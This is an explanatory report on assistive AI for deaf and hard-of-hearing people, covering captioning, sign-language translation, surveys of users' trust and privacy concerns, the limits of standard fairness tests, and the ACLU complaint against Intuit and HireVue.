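# Why disabled people may be reasonably cautious of AI: fairness, privacy and trust in assistive technology for deaf and hard-of-hearing people

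## Deaf and hard-of-hearing people, their AI tools, and what makes caution reasonable

Assistive AI is artificial intelligence that makes something accessible to a disabled person, for example by captioning a meeting for a deaf person or describing a photograph aloud for a blind person. Its makers usually present it as a way to remove barriers, but many disabled people who use it are also wary of it. A tool may fail some users more often than others, and published tests may not show this. It may collect data that reveals more about users than they want to share. Users may have no way to check its output. A hospital or university that has bought the tool may also decide it no longer needs to pay for an interpreter. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people face all of these problems, mainly with automatic captions and sign language translation.

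### Who the users are

Deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) people are all those with hearing loss, whether they sign, speak or do both. They number over 1.5 billion, according to *Nothing about us without us* (2025), an international survey on sign language technology. Most of them have fairly mild losses. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Deafness and hearing loss* (2025), estimates that 430 million people have disabling hearing loss, which it defines as a loss greater than 35 decibels in the better ear. Disabling loss is common among older people, affecting more than a quarter of those over 60.

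Signers are a minority within this population. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Frequently asked questions* puts the number of people in signing deaf communities at more than 70 million, about one for every six people with disabling hearing loss. WHO says hard-of-hearing people usually communicate in speech and get help from hearing aids, cochlear implants and captions. Around 48% of deaf and hard-of-hearing children use speech only, according to *The contribution of phonological knowledge, memory, and language background to reading comprehension*.

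Lowercase "deaf" describes a person's hearing, while capitalized "Deaf" describes someone who belongs to a community that shares a sign language and a culture. *Towards equitable artificial intelligence for deaf and hard of hearing* (Loughrey, Brosens and colleagues, 2026) notes that many members of this community regard themselves as a linguistic minority rather than as disabled people. *Community and Culture*, a guide from the National Association of the Deaf, the main American advocacy group, leaves the choice between an audiological and a cultural view to the individual. It also explains why many people reject the term "hearing-impaired", which treats hearing as the standard and anything else as a defect. The difference matters for technology because a developer who thinks of deafness only as missing sound will build for hard-of-hearing people and may offer little to Deaf signers.

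Hearing people often don't realize that sign languages are languages in their own right. NIDCD, the US government's institute for research on deafness, describes American Sign Language (ASL) as completely separate from English, with its own rules for forming and ordering words. English speakers can turn a statement into a question by raising the pitch of their voice, while ASL users raise their eyebrows, widen their eyes and tilt their bodies forward. Linguists call such movements of the face, head and body non-manual markers, and a system that tracks only the hands will miss them. Sign languages also differ between countries. Someone who knows ASL may not understand British Sign Language, even though the hearing populations of the two countries share English. The World Federation of the Deaf counts more than 200 national sign languages, and the United Nations gives a figure of more than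 300.

For many signers, written English is a second language, and it is awkward to learn because ASL has no sounds and few obvious links to English spelling, according to *Fingerspelling as a Novel Gateway into Reading Fluency in Deaf Bilinguals*. Nine in ten children who are deaf at birth have hearing parents, according to NIDCD, and those parents often start learning to sign only when the child does, which adds to the difficulty. In *Sign Language Ability in Young Deaf Signers Predicts Comprehension of Written Sentences* (Andrew, Hoshooley and Joanisse, 2014), 51 signers aged 7 to 19 matched written English sentences to pictures, and those with stronger ASL did better. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a solid first language, signed or spoken, supports the second. Many Deaf people read English very well, but for those who don't, even a perfect English caption gives only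 partial access.

### The tools and what they do

Automatic captioning uses automatic speech recognition (ASR) to turn speech into text. It is available on phones, in video meetings and, more recently, in smart glasses, which show the words in the wearer's field of view.

Sign-to-text works in the opposite direction, turning signing in front of a camera into written language. Google brought the technique to consumer phones in August 2026 with a model named SL2T. According to Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users’ hands* (2026), software on the phone extracts pose landmarks, the coordinates of points on the signer's body, and a server translates the sequence of coordinates into English text. A Deaf user can sign a web search or a message anywhere they would otherwise type. The feature first ran only on Google's Pixel 11. Schenck's *Google expands Gboard’s sign language interpreter*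 (2026) reports that Google extended it to some Samsung, Motorola and older Pixel phones on 1 December 2026.

A signing avatar is a computer-generated figure that produces signing from text or speech. Signapse's *AI Sign Language Translator*, for example, is a commercial product that turns English into video in British or American Sign Language. *Towards AI-Driven Sign Language Generation with Non-Manual Markers*, by Zhang, Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues, identifies grammar and facial expression as the weak points of such systems. To hold a conversation, a Deaf person and a hearing person who doesn't sign need a sign-to-text tool for the Deaf person's signing and captions or an avatar for the hearing person's speech.

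Sound alert systems use a microphone to detect sounds such as a knock at the door or a baby crying, then notify the user with a visual message or a vibration. The hard part is choosing which sounds to report. Even a quiet office contains a ticking clock, squeaking chairs, typing and traffic outside. *Fairness Issues in AI Systems that Augment Sensory Abilities* (Findlater, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) recounts a study in which most DHH participants wanted the system to filter out such noise. But users seldom get to decide which sounds count as unimportant.

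AI hearing aids process sound so that speech stands out from background noise. Phone makers are also connecting hearing aids to their assistants. Holt (2026), in *December's Android Drop brings Tap to Share and ASL transcription*, reports an Android update that lets people control hearing aids through Google's Gemini. Text assistants, including Gemini, answer written requests in writing, so they suit deaf people who are comfortable with the written language better than voice assistants do. A signer might use one to check the wording of a letter to a landlord.

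### Fairness, privacy, trust and reliance

Here, a tool such as a caption app is fair if it works about as well for one group of users as for another and its errors do not repeatedly affect the same people. Privacy here means a person's control over who learns what about them.

Trust is the expectation that a tool will do what the user needs when failure would cause harm. Distrust is the expectation that it will fail, or that it will serve somebody else at the user's expense. Someone opening an app for the first time may have neither expectation. Reliance means acting on the tool's output. A patient with no interpreter may rely on captions they distrust because the alternative is to guess what is being said.

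People can trust a tool more or less than its quality warrants. Findlater and colleagues cite research in which blind people tended to believe inaccurate computer descriptions of images. They also cite users who asked sighted people to double-check the output, which guards against error but gives up some of the independence the tool was meant to provide. These users could not see for themselves whether the output was right, and a deaf person reading captions has the same problem. Reasonable caution therefore means limiting one's reliance on a tool based on its likely errors, the harm they could cause, the chance of noticing them, and what the user gives up to use it.

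### An early statement of the case for caution

Six researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology in the United States set out most of the grounds for caution in a short position paper, *Artificial Intelligence Fairness in the Context of Accessibility Research on Intelligent Systems* (Kafle, Glasser and colleagues, 2019). They argued largely from their own work on captions and animated signing.

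The group began with training data. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, so they tend to do worse on people missing from those examples. The group had found that speech recognition works poorly on the speech of deaf and hard-of-hearing people, and thought this was probably because developers had trained it on few such voices. Signers have a similar problem with emotion-detection software. Facial movement is part of the grammar of sign languages, and the software sometimes labels someone who is only signing as angry.

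Their next concern was opacity. People cannot interpret the numbers inside a neural network, so even specialists often cannot explain a particular mistake. Kafle and colleagues argued that this makes it harder to campaign for accessible technology. Organisations of disabled people have had to fight for such technology, and a proprietary system that makes unpredictable errors is much harder to investigate or argue over. Opacity also affects individual users. DHH people in the group's caption studies wanted automatic captions despite their imperfections, but they also wanted some indication of when to believe them.

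The researchers also warned that officials and managers may buy an access tool to save the cost of interpreters before the tool is good enough to replace them. They partly blamed exaggerated news reports, and argued that computing experts have a duty not to overclaim. They recalled that in 2018 the world federations of deaf people and of sign language interpreters had warned against hasty use of signing avatars. Coverage of Google's sign-to-text feature suggests that news reports still exaggerate. In August, Glenn (2026) included the feature's limit in the headline, *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’*, but in December Schenck assured readers that their phone was ready to be an "on-demand ASL interpreter".

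Poor metrics make such claims harder to test. Speech researchers usually score their systems by word error rate (WER), which is the number of words wrongly substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. WER treats all words equally, so losing the "not" in "do not take this with alcohol" counts the same as losing a "the". Kafle and colleagues had proposed a different score and found it agreed better with the opinions of DHH users. They worried more that engineers improve whatever they measure, so a whole field can spend years improving something its users don't need.

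Finally, AI systems require certain abilities of people. Voice assistant users must speak in a way the software can recognise, and applicants in automated job interviews must have the tone of voice and facial expressions that the software associates with confidence to do well. Kafle and colleagues saw precedents in the printed book, which shut out people who could not see or hold it, and in the graphical computer screen, which shut out blind people who had managed well with typed commands. In those cases, it was clear what the user had to do, and engineers could build a screen reader to do it another way. But nobody can say exactly what makes a neural network classify a voice as confident, so makers of assistive devices have no clear target.

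The 2019 paper is limited as evidence because it is an argument with examples, many of them from one laboratory, and contains no estimate of how often these failures occur. Parts of it are also out of date. Google DeepMind trained SL2T on more than 100,000 hours of data in over 50 sign languages, so the best sign-to-text systems no longer simply lack data, though the total hours don't show whom the data left out. The paper's general concerns have held up better. In a narrative review seven years later, Loughrey and colleagues still found that the main problems included under-representation in training data and claims that overstate how ready the technology is, though they added no measurements of their own. They also stress privacy, which the 2019 paper hardly covers. Findlater and colleagues, also in 2019, noted that a device that listens all the time for a deaf user also picks up everyone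 nearby, and that users may feel pressured to give up privacy to get help.

### When reliance pays

A simple rule brings most of these considerations together. It treats each use of a tool as a small bet, with five quantities:

- B is the benefit of correct output over the next best option.
- e is the chance of a serious error, one that changes what the user understands or does in a way that matters.
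- d is the chance of noticing such an error in time.
- C is the cost of an error that goes unnoticed.
- P is the privacy cost of using the tool at all.

The output is free of serious error with probability 1 − e, and the user then gains B. An error slips past the user with probability e(1 − d), and costs C. The user pays P either way. Reliance therefore pays when

(1 − e)B > e(1 − d)C + P

Suppose the tool makes a serious error one time in twenty (e = 0.05), the user catches half of those errors (d = 0.5), and the tool does no harm to privacy (P = 0). The rule and the numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

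| Situation | B | C | Expected gain, (1 − e)B | Expected loss, e(1 − d)C | Rely on the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Medical visit, interpreter available | 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 2.5 | No |
| Medical visit, no interpreter to be had | 5 | 100 | 4.75 | 2.5 | Yes |

The software is the same in all three rows. A person who uses it with friends but refuses it at the clinic is being consistent, and so is one who refuses it on Monday but accepts it on Tuesday because the interpreter cancelled. The situation in the bottom row is common. In *U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation*, Tran, Ladner and Bragg start from the fact that there are too few interpreters to meet the need, so the alternative to the software is often no interpretation at all.

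The answer in that row is easily reversed, however. If the tool makes serious errors twice as often for a particular user, because of an accent or a regional way of signing, then e is 0.1, the expected gain falls to 4.5 and the expected loss rises to 5. That user should not rely on it, even though the average user should. The same happens if the user cannot notice errors. With d at zero and e back at 0.05, the expected loss is again 5, against an expected gain of 4.75. Fluent output makes errors harder to notice. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, a passage about a feathered bird of prey came out as a well-formed English sentence about a creature that "eats grey". A reader will notice that error, but a wrong dose or date in an equally fluent sentence would look normal.

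Privacy can decide whether the tool is worth using when the stakes are otherwise low. In the casual chat, any P above 0.9 makes it not worth using, and some people may well object that strongly to having a company's server process their private conversations.

The rule treats a noticed error as harmless, although in a consultation it takes up time and perhaps tries the doctor's patience. It also assumes that users know e and d, which they rarely do, and it takes the next best option as given. The tool is the same in the second and third rows, but in the third the interpreter is gone. If correct output is worth 1 more than an interpreter and 5 more than nothing, the interpreter was worth 4 more than nothing. A patient who now relies on the tool can expect 4.75 − 2.5, or 2.25. Using the tool is the right decision for that patient, but they are worse off than when they had an interpreter. A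 clinic that cancelled its interpreters therefore could not take heavy use of the software as proof that patients prefer it.

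## What disabled people say about trusting AI

Several research groups have asked disabled people directly whether they trust AI, because people can use a tool heavily without trusting it. Most respondents want the technology but also worry about it. Much of the worry is about who makes the tools, who profits from them and how well they work.

### Opinions on sign language technology

*Nothing about us without us* is the survey with the widest geographical reach. Its four researchers, all hearing, contacted more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries, posted in 39 Facebook groups for Deaf communities, and left flyers at a university that specialises in deaf education. They offered the questionnaire in ten written languages but no sign languages, and promised the World Federation of the Deaf $5 for each of the first 1,000 responses. They received 42 responses between June 2024 and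 May 2025. Of the respondents, 21 described themselves as Deaf, 12 as hard of hearing and 9 as hearing.

The researchers defined sign language technology broadly, to include dictionaries and teaching tools as well as translation. Respondents chose their concerns from a list of five and could add their own. The two most common concerns, with 28 votes each, were that hearing people would make money from the technology and that few deaf people were leading the work or contributing to it. Among Deaf respondents, 81% chose the concern about money, compared with only 33% of hearing respondents. Of the 33 respondents who were not hearing, 25 chose it. Only one respondent had no concerns.

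In written comments, one respondent, a deaf researcher, said they had loved working in the field but felt slowly pushed out of it. Another dismissed most of the products as "vanity projects by hearing dilettantes" and feared that hearing people would make even less effort once they believed an app had solved the problem. In a discussion paper on AI, the British Deaf Association similarly complains of "little effective engagement" with signers.

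System performance worried 11 of 21 Deaf respondents (52%) but only 3 of 12 hard-of-hearing ones (25%). The researchers suggest that captions already meet many hard-of-hearing people's needs, while signers depend on sign language translation, which is less accurate. That is plausible, but even if the two groups were equally worried, samples this small would show a difference at least this large about one time in six.

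Respondents also rated their own signing from 0 to 5, and those at the top level chose more concerns than weaker signers did. The researchers think fluent signers may be more alert to what the technology could damage. However, 13 of the 15 people at the top level were Deaf, and 8 of the 14 at levels 0 to 2 were hearing, so the comparison by skill largely repeats the comparison between Deaf and hearing people.

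The evidence on countries is even more limited. Of the 14 respondents who had lived somewhere with a law recognising a sign language, half saw deafness purely as a cultural identity, compared with about a fifth of the other 28. It is unclear what this means for technology. People with the purely cultural view were less likely than those who saw deafness as both a culture and a disability to say that experience had made them more positive about the technology (31% against 46%). But they were more likely to want somebody to develop it (77% against 62%). In a Northeastern University news article about the study, *Survey finds skepticism of sign language tech among Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing community*, the researchers add that people with little access to translation services were more optimistic, and that respondents in the United States were especially worried about privacy.

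Privacy was not on the international survey's list of concerns, though, so its absence from the top concerns doesn't mean that deaf people outside the United States don't care about it. The researchers based their shorter list on an earlier American survey by Tran and colleagues, in which 32 DHH signers chose from 41 possible concerns. Of the 32, 29 chose at least one concern about data privacy. In the same survey, 91% chose each of two other concerns, hearing people profiting from ASL and systems missing ASL grammar. Money clearly ranked above performance in the international survey, perhaps partly because of how the researchers worded the options.

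Despite these worries, 62% of Deaf and 67% of hard-of-hearing respondents to the international survey said that sign language technology should go ahead. Only one DHH respondent said no. The remaining third chose "other", and some wrote that their support depended on Deaf people leading the work. More than 80% of both groups expected the technology to make services more widely available. One person said that speech recognition had changed their life because captions let them follow YouTube, which they used to ignore. All of them answered before Google put sign-to-text on phones in August 2026, so their views of translation are based on earlier systems or on what they expected.

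### Disabled and nondisabled AI users compared

*The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of both disabled and nondisabled people, so it can be used to check whether disabled people are warier of AI than others. The researchers surveyed 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled adults in the United States for the American Foundation for the Blind between July and October 2025. More than 15 disability organisations helped with the survey, and people could answer online, by phone or in ASL. Everyone in the sample used AI at least occasionally, and 40% had a master's degree or a doctorate. Only 88 were deaf or hard of hearing, while 368 were blind or had low vision.

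The team asked people to imagine that they needed technical support and would have to share something sensitive, such as an account number. 75% of disabled and 69% of nondisabled participants preferred a human to a chatbot. This six-point gap is small, and in random samples of this size it would have a margin of error of more than four points either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from about two to ten points. The report's summary gives a single figure of 73% for all participants. The kind of information mattered more than disability. When the request involved nothing sensitive, 55% of all participants wanted a human, 18 points lower.

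When asked to weigh privacy against the independence and efficiency that AI offers, however, 36% of disabled people put privacy first, compared with 43% of nondisabled people. *Exploring the Utility of Digital Voice Assistants for Primary Care Patients* found similar opinions among people with and without disabilities, and less concern about privacy among those with visual disabilities. One possible reason is that a blind person who doesn't use AI to read a bank letter may have to show it to a relative or neighbour, which also means giving up some privacy.

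Whether people prefer AI or a human to read sensitive material can depend on what happens to the data. Silverman and colleagues asked people who already used AI for image descriptions whether they would let it read something sensitive. If the tool neither saved nor shared the images, 60% of blind and low-vision users preferred it to a human reader, as did 55% of sighted users. If the tool shared the images with a technology company, those figures dropped to 16% and 21%.

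Participants reported several benefits. Among those who used AI for notes and writing, 45% said it saved them a lot of time and 41% said it saved them a little. A quarter of disabled participants used captions at work, compared with 14% of nondisabled participants. Some students valued an AI tutor that never lost patience with them, and one disabled person who had tried AI for therapy felt "less judged by a bot". Opinion was more divided on AI at work, with 56% saying it made their job easier and 44% saying it made their job harder.

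Disabled and nondisabled people differed more clearly in how often they reported harm. About 16% of disabled caption users (72 people) and 6% of nondisabled caption users (15 people) described a mistake that had hurt them or made their life harder. In one case, the captions gave the wrong date for the user's citizenship ceremony. Disabled people may report more harm because they depend on captions more, or because some of them cannot check the captions against the sound.

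### Deaf users of text AI

Deaf people were using chatbots before consumer sign-to-text. Huffman, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *We do use it, but not how hearing people think*, surveyed 80 deaf and hard-of-hearing adults in the United States and interviewed 11, two of whom had also taken the survey. They recruited through social media, email lists, a deaf non-profit organisation and a university, and provided everything in ASL and English. They discarded ten responses that came from bots.

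Sixty-eight of the 80 participants had used text AI, mostly ChatGPT, and more than two-thirds of the full sample used it at least several times a week. Many wanted help with written English. One participant preferred the software to a tutor because they weren't embarrassed when it corrected their grammar. Another used it to reword angry messages to hearing relatives and felt closer to their family as a result. In the same questionnaire, users estimated how often they felt anxious about writing to hearing people with and without AI. Ten users (15%) said they felt anxious every day without it, and four (6%) said they did with it.

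The most common difficulty, reported by 44% of users, was asking the chatbot questions in English. Others objected to the tone of the answers. One saw "white hearing culture" in the software's version of professional writing. Of the 12 people who had never used text AI, six said they lacked trust in it, four had privacy concerns and four were unsure what it could do. Half of the 12 did not know whether they would try it in future.

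*Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) found mixed opinions on privacy among deaf and hard-of-hearing participants who tried several ways of controlling a voice assistant. Many were comfortable with AI learning their habits to predict what they wanted. Some were not, including one who tried to avoid giving it personal information and found the prospect "a little scary".

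### Accuracy, motives and refusal

Researchers may count doubts about a tool's accuracy, doubts about its makers' motives, and refusal to use it all as distrust, but each calls for a different response. For example, a more accurate translator would not satisfy someone who objects to hearing people profiting from ASL, and a company run by Deaf people could still sell a bad translator.

Survey questions often don't separate different reasons for distrust. In the international survey, the option about system performance listed worse results for some users as an example, so a person choosing it might have been thinking of errors in general or of unfairness. In Huffman and colleagues' study, the six non-users who lacked trust might have doubted the answers or the company. *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia*, a British study of older adults, groups doubts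 about accuracy, fear of hacking and complaints about weak regulation under the single theme of "mistrust".

Two of the surveys give enough detail to separate these attitudes among DHH respondents.

| Attitude | *Nothing about us without us* (33 DHH people) | Tran and colleagues (32 DHH people) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about accuracy | 14 worried about system performance | 29 worried about missing ASL grammar |
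| Doubt about motives | 25 worried about hearing people making money | 29 worried about hearing people profiting from ASL |
| Rejection | 1 opposed development | 1 was not comfortable using translation |

Most respondents suspected the motives behind the technology, but almost none rejected it outright. Someone who opposes a technology's development might still need to use it. In Tran and colleagues' survey, 78% rated their willingness to use automatic translation as high as possible for at least one setting. They were most willing to use it when going into a business. For medical visits, most were either fully willing or not willing at all.

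Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, show that one person can hold several of these attitudes. They ran seven focus groups with 20 disabled people, five of them DHH, recruited through American community organisations and participants' contacts. A participant they call Amy suspected that companies were selling her data and said she trusted no generative AI tool. But she used AI to transcribe her Zoom classes, because her school provided no transcription and she might otherwise have had to retake the course. Michelle doubted AI's accuracy, so she trusted it more when little was at stake and she planned to revise the output anyway.

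Three of the 20 did not use generative AI. Accuracy was only one of the reasons people gave for avoiding AI. Sophia objected to its energy and water use and to the companies' secrecy, and she refused to pay for a transcription service she found unreliable. Bond feared misuse of personal information. Jasmine, who communicates mainly in ASL, worried that someone could copy her voice, but she also found the tools awkward because they didn't understand signing. If a survey recorded only that she distrusts AI, the tools' makers might never learn that she found them hard to use.

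### Whether the distrust is justified

People's attitudes towards a tool are poor evidence of how well it works, though they do show how people feel about it. One respondent to the international survey had no experience of sign language technology but distrusted all of it because they had seen how inaccurate automatic captions were. That may be a sensible guess, but only testing the translation could show whether it was right.

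Users may also overrate a tool. In Silverman and colleagues' survey, 56% of disabled people who used AI image descriptions rated them "mostly accurate", compared with 46% of nondisabled users. For captions, the figures were about 51% of disabled users and 59% of nondisabled users. The researchers infer that disabled people can detect errors in captions more easily than errors in image descriptions. If so, some blind users overrate the descriptions because they cannot see the mistakes. But the result for captions may not apply to deaf readers, because deaf and hard-of-hearing people made up at most a fifth of the disabled caption users in the sample, and many of the others could compare the words with the sound.

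In the rule for when relying on AI is worthwhile, people's opinions are therefore a weak guide to e, the chance of a serious error, and to d, the chance of noticing one. They are a much better guide to P, the harm from lost privacy, because that depends partly on how much a person minds being recorded. Doubts about motives can be only partly tested. Researchers can check whether a company sells its users' data or employs Deaf people in senior posts, but no test could show that a Deaf person is wrong to object when hearing people profit from Deaf people's language.

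The samples limit what anyone can conclude about deaf people in general. In the international survey, 25 of the 33 DHH respondents worried about hearing people making money. If the respondents were a random sample, we could estimate the true share at between about 59% and 87%. That would support the claim that most DHH people share the worry, but it would be too imprecise to rank concerns with similar totals. But the respondents volunteered, so they may differ from other DHH people in ways that a margin of error doesn't account for.

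It is hard to say which way this pushed the results. People with strong opinions are probably more likely to answer a survey. But in *Dialogue matters. Exploring Deaf people’s research experiences in Poland*, Deaf participants described mutual trust as a condition for taking part in research fully, so the most distrustful may never have replied to four hearing researchers. Signers who find the written language difficult may benefit most from translation and have the most trouble checking it, and a questionnaire available only in writing would have discouraged them from answering.

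Many studies, including the one by Silverman and colleagues, recruit only people who already use the technology. The 216 participants in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) all had to be regular caption users, and *More Than Just Access* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 blind and low-vision people who had used generative AI. Such samples suit research into how people cope with a tool's faults, but they miss anyone who gave up on it or never started. Amy's case shows that a person can depend on a tool she distrusts, but estimating how many people do would require a large random sample that included non-users, with signers able to answer in their own language.

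## Why standard fairness tests miss disability

Surveys cannot show how often a tool fails, or for whom, so developers have to test it. The usual fairness tests compare groups of people, and researchers have applied them mainly to race and gender. Testers need to know who belongs to each group and have enough people in each one. They often don't know who is disabled and have too few disabled people to compare, so a tool can pass the test and still fail deaf people badly.

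### Two measures of fairness

Suppose an employer uses software to pick applicants for a job. One common measure, equal selection rates, requires the software to pick the same share of each group:

P(selected | deaf) = P(selected | hearing)

The other, equal error rates, requires it to make mistakes equally often in each group. It should wrongly reject the same share of qualified people and wrongly select the same share of unqualified people:

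P(rejected | qualified, deaf) = P(rejected | qualified, hearing)

P(selected | unqualified, deaf) = P(selected | unqualified, hearing)

Captioning software doesn't select anybody, so for captions only error rates matter. For hiring software, selection rates and error rates can give different results. For example, a system that scores transcripts of spoken interviews might garble deaf applicants' speech so badly that it chooses among them almost at random.

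| | Hearing applicants | Deaf applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 20 |
| Selected | 300 (30%) | 6 (30%) |
| Qualified but rejected | 120 of 400 (30%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Unqualified but selected | 20 of 600 (3%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

An employer who compared only selection rates would call this system fair, although it turned away three-quarters of the qualified deaf applicants.

Both measures require the employer to know which applicants are deaf. To compare error rates, the employer must also know who was qualified, and employers seldom find out how well the people they rejected would have done. Comparing error rates also leaves fewer people to count, and the 75% figure depends on only eight of the 20 deaf applicants.

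### Unknown membership and small groups

Many disabled people keep their disability to themselves, often with good reason. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) cites a field experiment in which cover letters that mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome received 26% fewer positive replies from employers, even though neither condition was likely to affect the work. Disability also varies in severity and can come and go, so some people have no clear answer to a yes-or-no question about it. Organisations are also storing less personal data, partly because of European privacy law, so they may have no record of disability to use in fairness tests.

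Removing disability from the data doesn't stop software from responding to it. Someone's use of video captions may indicate that they are deaf, and a gap in employment or a slow test time may reflect another disability. A system can learn from these clues, but without a record of who is disabled, nobody can check whether it has.

Even when people disclose a disability, "disabled" is too broad a category for most tests. Trewin and colleagues give the example of an inaccessible online test, which shuts out people who can use only a keyboard but doesn't affect wheelchair users. Combining the two groups makes the failure look smaller, because the wheelchair users' results are normal. "Deaf" is also too broad, because a hiring system that can process a deaf person's speech may be unable to handle an applicant who signs through an interpreter.

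Dividing people more finely solves this but soon produces very small groups. Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, point to the "long tail" of uncommon disabilities and to people with more than one disability. Loughrey and colleagues add that disadvantages of race, gender and disability can compound one another. A system might therefore treat both deaf people and Indigenous people acceptably on average but fail deaf Indigenous people.

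Disabled people may also be missing from the data before any test begins. Developers often delete extreme values as measurement errors, but some of those values come from people who speak or move unusually. When developers merge databases, they may drop anyone who is missing from one of them, such as a person without fingers who has no fingerprint record. Hiring models often learn from data on an employer's current staff, which may not include anyone who works through a sign language interpreter.

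### What averages and small samples hide

Suppose testers run 10,000 clips of equal length through a speech recogniser. It gets 5% of the words wrong in 9,900 of the clips and 60% wrong in the other 100, which come from deaf speakers. The average is:

(0.99 × 5%) + (0.01 × 60%) = 4.95% + 0.60% = 5.55%

A buyer who saw only the 5.55% would not know that the product was nearly useless for deaf speakers. These numbers are invented, but real recognisers also do much worse on deaf people's speech.

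The average also gives engineers little reason to fix the problem. Cutting the deaf speakers' error rate to 5% would improve the average by 0.55 points, but so would cutting everyone else's from 5% to about 4.4%, which may be much easier. The average can even improve while the product gets worse for deaf speakers. If their error rate rose to 70% and everyone else's fell to 4.8%, the average would drop to 5.45%.

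Testers can avoid this by publishing a subgroup result, a separate score for deaf speakers. But they need enough people to make it informative. Suppose 20 deaf people try a system and it fails two of them. The observed failure rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 3% to 30%. (This uses the Wilson method, which suits small samples.)

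If the system fails 5% of hearing users, this test cannot show whether it fails deaf people at the same rate or five times as often. A system with a true failure rate of 5% would fail at least two people out of 20 about a quarter of the time. Even if a system failed none of the 20, its true failure rate could be as high as 16%. To estimate a 10% failure rate to within about three percentage points, the testers would need roughly 385 people, and another 385 for each further subgroup.

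A small test can still expose a very bad system. If the system had failed 12 of the 20, the interval would run from about 39% to 78%, far above 5%. A developer who can find only 20 deaf testers should still run the test but not treat a good result as proof of fairness.

### When software judges people

A person reading captions can decide how far to rely on them. But when an employer or examiner uses software to judge someone, they decide whether to rely on it, and the person being judged suffers if it is wrong. That person may not know software was involved.

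Emotion detection software, for example, sometimes mistakes a signer's grammar for anger, as Kafle and colleagues noted. ASL users typically lower their eyebrows when they ask a "who" or "what" question, as people also do when they are angry. The software can also mistake the raised eyebrows of a yes-or-no question for surprise.

A signer asking a question may also be showing emotion, so software can't solve this by ignoring every grammatical expression. *Emotion Recognition in Signers* (2025) notes that grammatical and emotional expressions often occur at the same time. Researchers have done little work on separating the two. According to *Emotion Recognition in Sign Language Conversation* (2026), a survey of more than 200 papers on sign language recognition included none on emotion.

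*EmoSign* (2025) is one of the few datasets for this purpose. Three Deaf signers labelled its 200 ASL clips with ten categories of emotion. If each clip showed one emotion and all ten were equally common, there would be only 20 clips of each, too few to measure an error rate precisely. The paper also describes earlier findings that angry signers produce shorter sentences with more angular movements. Software that analyses only the face would miss these cues and could still mistake a question for anger.

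Trewin and colleagues warn that security software could label a signer as angry and therefore a possible threat, but they give no figure for how often this happens. Guo and colleagues expect similar mistakes with autistic people and with people whose faces move less after a stroke, but present these as hypotheses for others to test.

Fraud detection and exam proctoring systems carry a more general risk, because they often look for unusual behaviour and disabled people may behave unusually for innocent reasons. A deaf candidate may keep looking away from the screen to watch an interpreter, and someone using assistive technology may take longer to answer. If a proctoring system monitors 1,000 candidates, 20 of them signers, and flags ten signers and ten others, it flags only 2% of candidates overall. But each signer is about 50 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else.

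Automated job interviews can combine several of these problems. Some systems analyse eye gaze, voice and facial movement, and Trewin and colleagues expect them to screen out autistic people who avoid eye contact and deaf people who don't speak. Others depend on speech recognition because they score a transcript of what applicants say.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, filed a complaint against Intuit and HireVue on behalf of a Deaf Pawnee woman identified as D.K. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she worked for Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, and HireVue sells a platform for recorded video interviews.

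D.K. uses ASL and also speaks English with a deaf accent. She began advising Intuit's customers in late 2019, and they rated her well, but Intuit's software gave her low marks for how closely she followed her scripts. The software misrecognized her speech and recorded departures from the script that she had not made. Her supervisors told her that nobody could fix the measurement, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat. She still earned a bonus every year, and in 2021 Intuit promoted her to a post supporting a team of about 400 tax associates. In 2023 she warned the head of the company's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants.

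The following year her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion, and Intuit asked her to take a HireVue interview. She requested a human captioner so she could follow the spoken questions. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in the software, but when she started the interview there was no such option. She had to use her web browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words. Intuit rejected her in August 2024. In September she received an email advising her to give more concise and direct answers and to "practice active listening".

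The ACLU argues that HireVue's technology probably marked her down. According to the ACLU, the platform can turn an applicant's speech into text, use a second AI system to interpret the text, and score the result against the skills the employer wants. A transcription error could therefore affect both the interpretation and the score.

Both companies deny wrongdoing. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told the trade publication HR Dive that the complaint was based on a mistaken assumption and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

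The two sides disagree about whether AI scored D.K. The ACLU's main evidence that it did is the feedback email, which D.K. thought was automated because of its return address and generic wording. If Friedman is right, the allegation about AI scoring fails, but the one about captions would still stand, because an applicant who can't follow the questions is at a disadvantage whether software or a person marks the answers. The earlier trouble with the script-monitoring software is also separate from HireVue, and Intuit's short statement did not address it specifically.

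A standard fairness test would do little to settle the dispute. The complaint gives no selection rates for deaf applicants and states only a belief that the people Intuit hired were not deaf or Indigenous or both. The ACLU relies instead on D.K.'s work record and on published studies of other speech recognition systems. This evidence makes its account plausible but cannot show what happened in her interview.

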